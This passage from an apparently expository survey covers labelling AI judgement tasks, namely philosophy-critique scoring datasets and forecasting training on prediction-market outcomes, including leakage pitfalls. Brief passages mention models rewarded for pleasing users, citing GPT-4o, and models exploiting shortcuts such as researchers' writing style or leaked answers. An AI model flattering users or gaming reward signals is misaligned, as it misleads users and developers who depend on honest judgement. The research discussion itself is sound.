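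The first critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This sounds right but is a mistake, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and it would be just as true if she were wrong. These are the scores from three of the researchers and from Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025:

| | Cooper | Oesterheld | Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
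| Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Everyone also gave the critique full marks for clarity and found no dead weight in it. Another critique places the hidden "ought" in premise 2, because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is already a moral claim. The same three people gave this critique overall scores of 1.00, 0.95 and 1.00. They didn't have to decide whom Bertie should marry, or whether a better argument could get from "is" to "ought".

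Cooper and colleagues measure the gap between two sets of scores as a weighted average of the differences:

gap = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term here is the absolute difference between the two scores. On the first critique, Oesterheld's gap from Cooper is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, and Nguyen's is 0.045. Opus 4's gap is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. This was one of its largest errors in the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it typical of how models fail. Opus 4 wrote a long, orderly assessment that didn't address whether reporting a belief is the same as endorsing it.

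### Agreement before and after discussion

Few cases are this clear-cut. To test agreement more thoroughly, four people scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Their average gaps from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.169.

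Much of this improvement may have come from careful rereading. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her scores before seeing anyone else's, and her gap fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She also had models' assessments, but they seemed to add little.

The "after" figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each person's scores count towards the average and everyone took part in the same discussion. TASTE's check against people outside the conversation is stricter. But the labellers also agreed fairly well without discussing every item together. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had scored, the gap between Oesterheld's scores and Cooper's first scores was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

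All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. One of the three was about what a text meant. The second was about a critique of the claim that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. The critique was that it seems odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how persuasive each labeller found the comparison. In the third, a text proposed moving households to mix ethnic groups evenly, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the labellers disagreed about whether the text had already allowed for such an obvious objection.

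The method doesn't keep labellers' own views out entirely, because when a critique rests on an intuition, a labeller has to decide whether they share it. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other labellers might have produced a different result.

### Style and a dominant labeller

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their dataset that matter a great deal for training. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the researchers' style without following the argument. The labellers weren't shown who had written a critique, but they could often guess, so style may have affected their scores too.

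The other weakness is that Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings and scored nearly every critique. One careful labeller is more consistent than a crowd, and her scores were close to her colleagues' on the critiques they shared. But a model trained on this data would mostly learn to predict one person's ratings. If she tends to underrate a certain kind of argument, no one could detect it from the hundreds of critiques that only she scored.

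Many texts also have only one critique, or only bad ones. That makes it hard to test whether a model can pick the best of several objections to the same text, which someone improving an argument would want it to do.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

An enlarged version of the dataset, called LMCA, has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. It makes up 60% of the index of models' reasoning on conceptual questions that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026). Another 20% is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The remaining 20% checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Consistency checks need no gold labels, but a model can pass that one by giving every claim the same probability.

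On the index, 0 is random guessing. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the human scores contain noise, so the highest realistic total is:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. The leading models' scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start becoming too easy in about a year. Fable 5 already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly.

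Opus 5 led this index but scored 51% on TASTE. TASTE is too small for one model's score to mean much, but the contrast is consistent with the difference between the tasks. A model can often find the flaw in a critique just by reading it closely, whereas the value of a research proposal depends partly on experiments that nobody has run.

LMCA is also easier to adapt for training, since its scores can help grade new work. A model judge can rate a critique of a text fairly accurately if it is given the rubric and three other scored critiques of that text. A developer could use those ratings as a reward. But if the enlarged dataset still links quality with the researchers' style, a model trained this way might learn the style first.

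### Which disagreements to talk away

Both projects set out to reduce disagreement, and discussion did this much better for the philosophers' arguments than for the research proposals. The longer discussions probably help explain this. Cooper and colleagues' meetings took more than half an hour of people's time per critique, while the TASTE researchers had 12 minutes for three proposals. Cooper's labellers were also a small group of collaborators who had worked out the scoring rules together. But the type of question surely matters too. Most of the labellers' disagreements were about what a text meant or how much a critique had to prove, which people can often settle by pointing to a sentence.

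When labellers disagree because of a mistake, rereading is the easiest remedy, and Emery Cooper's second check suggests that it can help a lot even without a meeting. Differences in priorities need another remedy. If one researcher values novelty and another prefers a project that two people can finish in four months, a single gold label makes one of them wrong for no good reason. A developer could keep both views by collecting separate scores for novelty and feasibility, much as Cooper and colleagues score centrality and strength separately. Cooper and colleagues also keep the original score when a labeller revises it, so others can see who changed their mind and why.

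The largest group of disagreements in TASTE is about what would happen if somebody tried the idea. These are conflicting predictions, not careless mistakes or matters of taste. Baig and colleagues suggest giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialities, which should make their predictions better informed, but somebody would still have to run the experiment to find out which specialist was right.

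## Using events as labels: training models to forecast

Research proposals are hard to label partly because nobody has run the experiments. A developer can label a forecast by waiting to see whether the event happens. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write in *Future-as-Label* that "time creates free supervision". Yet forecasting takes plenty of judgement, because a forecaster must decide which evidence matters, how far to trust it, and how to weigh conflicting reasons.

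### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap that Rahman and colleagues used to assess confidence after debates:

score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for a forecast of 0.8 is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

If the event's true chance is q, the expected score is:

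q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second part, q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The first part is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast has the best expected score. If the true chance is 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.20 for a forecast of 1.0 or 0.6. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage honest forecasts in this way, because every forecast above 0.5 gets the same expected reward. Penalties for wrong factual answers follow a similar principle, but they only teach a model whether to answer.

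An honest forecast gets a better score only on average. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an honest forecaster says 0.7 while an overconfident one says 0.9. The overconfident forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The honest forecaster leads by 0.04 on average, but it would take about 84 independent questions of this kind for that lead to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

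A single outcome can be poor evidence of how well a model reasoned, as a forecast in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) shows. In a test dated 11 June 2026, the model had to estimate the probability that Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign, and its reasoning covered what he might do if elected. It answered 20%, the question resolved as "no", and the forecast earned an excellent score of 0.04. In training, a score like that could reinforce reasoning that was two years out of date.

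### A small model trained on market questions

For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 63 cents implies a 63% chance. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gathered news headlines published before that date. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, took the question and headlines as input and produced written reasoning and a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score.

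The model was trained on each question once, in date order. The researchers write that on a second pass it "learns the future" and overfits badly, because it has already been trained on the outcomes.

Noisy outcomes also caused trouble for the standard training method. As in TruthRL, that method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model makes two forecasts:

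| Outcome | Reward for saying 0.9 | Reward for saying 1.0 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (90%) | −0.01 | 0 | 1.0, by 0.01 |
| Doesn't happen (10%) | −0.81 | −1 | 0.9, by 0.19 |

The honest forecast scores better on average because, in the rare cases where it does better, the gap is much larger. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal, so training pushes the model towards certainty nine times in ten and away from it just as hard the tenth time.

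The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts at or near the extremes (10% or below, or 90% or above), many of them at exactly 0 or 1. It gave a probability of 0.000 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Leaving out the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced Chinese or gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for that.

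For the final version they used another method that doesn't divide by the spread, added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles, and combined the forecasts of seven runs. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. To measure calibration, they sorted each forecaster's answers into ten equal groups by probability and compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns:

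| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Qwen 14B, after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The lead over o1, a much larger model, is small but statistically significant. That lead depends on the extra questions and the combined runs, since training on the 10,000 market questions alone gave a score of 0.199. The calibration gain is more impressive. The model was given only headlines, while traders could read anything.

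A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. To check for this, Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every test question, with one cent per share added for costs. The trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

### Letting the model find its own evidence

Using 2,113 Polymarket questions, Afifi and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, to search the web and read pages before forecasting. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

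They also report that it finished ahead of every leading model they tested. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at about a twentieth of the cost. A lead of 0.002 on so few questions is no evidence of greater skill, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, and they hid the price from the models. When the models could look up the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215. The market scored 0.189, and no model reliably beat it.

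Good evidence seems to matter for training as well as for testing. Afifi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jeen and colleagues on a model with about 120 billion parameters. Training raised the model's forecasting score by 7 points when the prompt included background research, but by only 3 when it didn't.

Another way to cope with noisy outcomes is to train on market prices instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes doing this with small Qwen models and 512 Polymarket questions. If an event has a 70% chance, its outcome will be 0 or 1, but the price may be 0.68, which is a much better target. The trained models beat the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 when each had only a few paragraphs of background. However, a price reflects what people believe, so this method gives up the main attraction of outcome labels, and the model can't use prices to learn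 where the crowd is wrong.

### How models compare with expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters compete with AI systems, known as bots. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that bots can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability each team gave to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

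Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each tournament:

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025 the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

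Training on outcomes probably explains little of this. In a survey after the spring tournament, the top ten respondents outside Metaculus all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. Stronger general models seem to explain most of it, along with software that searches for evidence and combines several forecasts.

A second comparison gave a similar result in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Earlier that year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November.

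Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models were compared with predictions superforecasters made in 2024 rather than current ones. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Some superforecasters add, in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement.

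The Metaculus results are better evidence on this point, because people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also changed his mind. He had written that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were close.

Markets remain harder to beat. Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given. None reliably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters' median forecast.

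### Waiting for answers or using old ones

Outcome labels aren't available until the events happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and updates the model when the answers come in. This works for questions about next week's news, but a question about 2040 can't be used this way until then.

Most developers therefore use past events and try to hide what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this goes wrong. One example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that it is being graded in 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" couldn't have been settled before then. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions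 were trivial for similar reasons.

Search engines also leak later information into searches limited to past dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from January to September 2024 about the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, they found one that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. Even when pages are dated correctly, today's search engine ranks them, and its ranking can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

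Questions written after the event can also reveal the answer. News reports mostly describe things that happened, so a model given those reports may generate a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

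Turtel and colleagues tested the model only on forecasts made after the last training question had resolved. They used only questions that had been due to close by the time they built the dataset, and they had OpenAI's o3 check the headlines for later information. They describe these last two precautions only for the test set. If a misdated headline in the training set gave away an answer, training would have rewarded the model for spotting it.

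Strict filters can also keep useful information from a model. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material with late dates and had another model inspect each result. In the Iran example, the filter rejected both pages the model tried to open in its first four turns, which may help explain why it relied on old news.

Once a model has learned in training who won an election, it has a large hint about who won the earlier primaries. Sorting the training questions by date prevents this, but by the time the model reaches June's questions, it has already learned May's outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that it therefore practises forecasting only a short way ahead.

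### Questions that somebody can settle

Forecasting datasets contain the questions that people can settle, which are not necessarily the most important ones. Turtel and colleagues' test set includes questions about whether Southampton would win on a given day and whether London's highest temperature would fall between 37 and 38°F. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts, and half of the 914 Polymarket questions were about sport.

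Even these questions sometimes need a human ruling. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in spring 2026, and Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or in ways that people disputed.

The Brier score also gives very little weight to rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0% scores only 0.01² = 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1%. That difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy insurance. A logarithmic score, such as the one Metaculus uses, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, but it also makes a wrongly settled question much more damaging.

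### Events that happen only once

Forecasting questions from the same year aren't all independent, because one event can affect the answers to many of them. Many political and economic outcomes in 2025, for example, depended on who had won the American election. Paleka and colleagues explain that if the odds were even, a forecaster who assumed one winner would have had a 50% chance of looking brilliant on all of those outcomes. Training on that year's outcomes could reward this lucky assumption over a careful average of both possibilities.

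In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argued that "grindability" matters as much as verifiability. He calls a task grindable if a model can attempt it thousands of times in identical conditions. Coding tasks are grindable because each of a thousand agents can have its own copy of the software. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but a shop will block a thousand bots trying its checkout. Patel thought this was an underrated reason models had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

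Models need repetition because they learn much less from each example than people do, but developers can't build copies of an election the way they can copy a website. Patel's other examples include starting a business and winning a court case. The result may take years, and nobody can go back, change one decision and see whether the result changes.

Forecasting is easier to practise than any of these because a model's private forecast doesn't change the event, so training can grade many attempts at the same question against one outcome. Afifi and colleagues used eight attempts per question. But if the outcome was a fluke, all eight grades are misleading.

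Decisions are even harder to label than forecasts. Suppose a firm asks a model which of two products to launch. The sales of the chosen product will show whether the sales forecast was good, but not whether the other product would have sold better, which is what the firm needed to know.

Patel suggests that models might practice in simulations they build themselves, though he calls this speculative. He also expects models to learn from real work, perhaps with a user giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a week. Such ratings would make human approval the label again, and would reward models for pleasing the user, as GPT-4o's training did.

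### Does the skill carry over?

AI companies hope that practice on checkable tasks will produce good judgement elsewhere. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and there is little evidence about forecasting in particular.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) comes closest to testing whether learning to forecast improves judgement on other kinds of questions. After researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on forecasting questions generated from news, it also gave fewer false answers on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. This improvement is useful, and it would make sense if the model learned to recognise its own uncertainty. But SimpleQA has an answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps with questions that lack one.

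It is also unclear whether training on one kind of forecasting helps with others. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that one model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money. A 2026 study of transfer from reasoning to forecasting states its finding in its title, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*.

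None of these studies tested judgements that no event will settle, such as whether an objection defeats a philosophical argument, and apparently no other published study has. There is some reason to expect forecasting training to help, because a better forecaster should be better at predicting whether a research idea will work, and conflicting predictions caused many of the disagreements in TASTE. But no outcome can show how much weight novelty should get relative to feasibility, so a model could become an excellent forecaster without getting any better at weighing such priorities.

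A developer could run the experiment fairly simply by training a model on outcomes alone and measuring its scores on TASTE and on Cooper and colleagues' philosophical critiques before and after. TASTE is so small that it could detect only a large improvement, but the philosophy dataset should be big enough to detect a smaller one.
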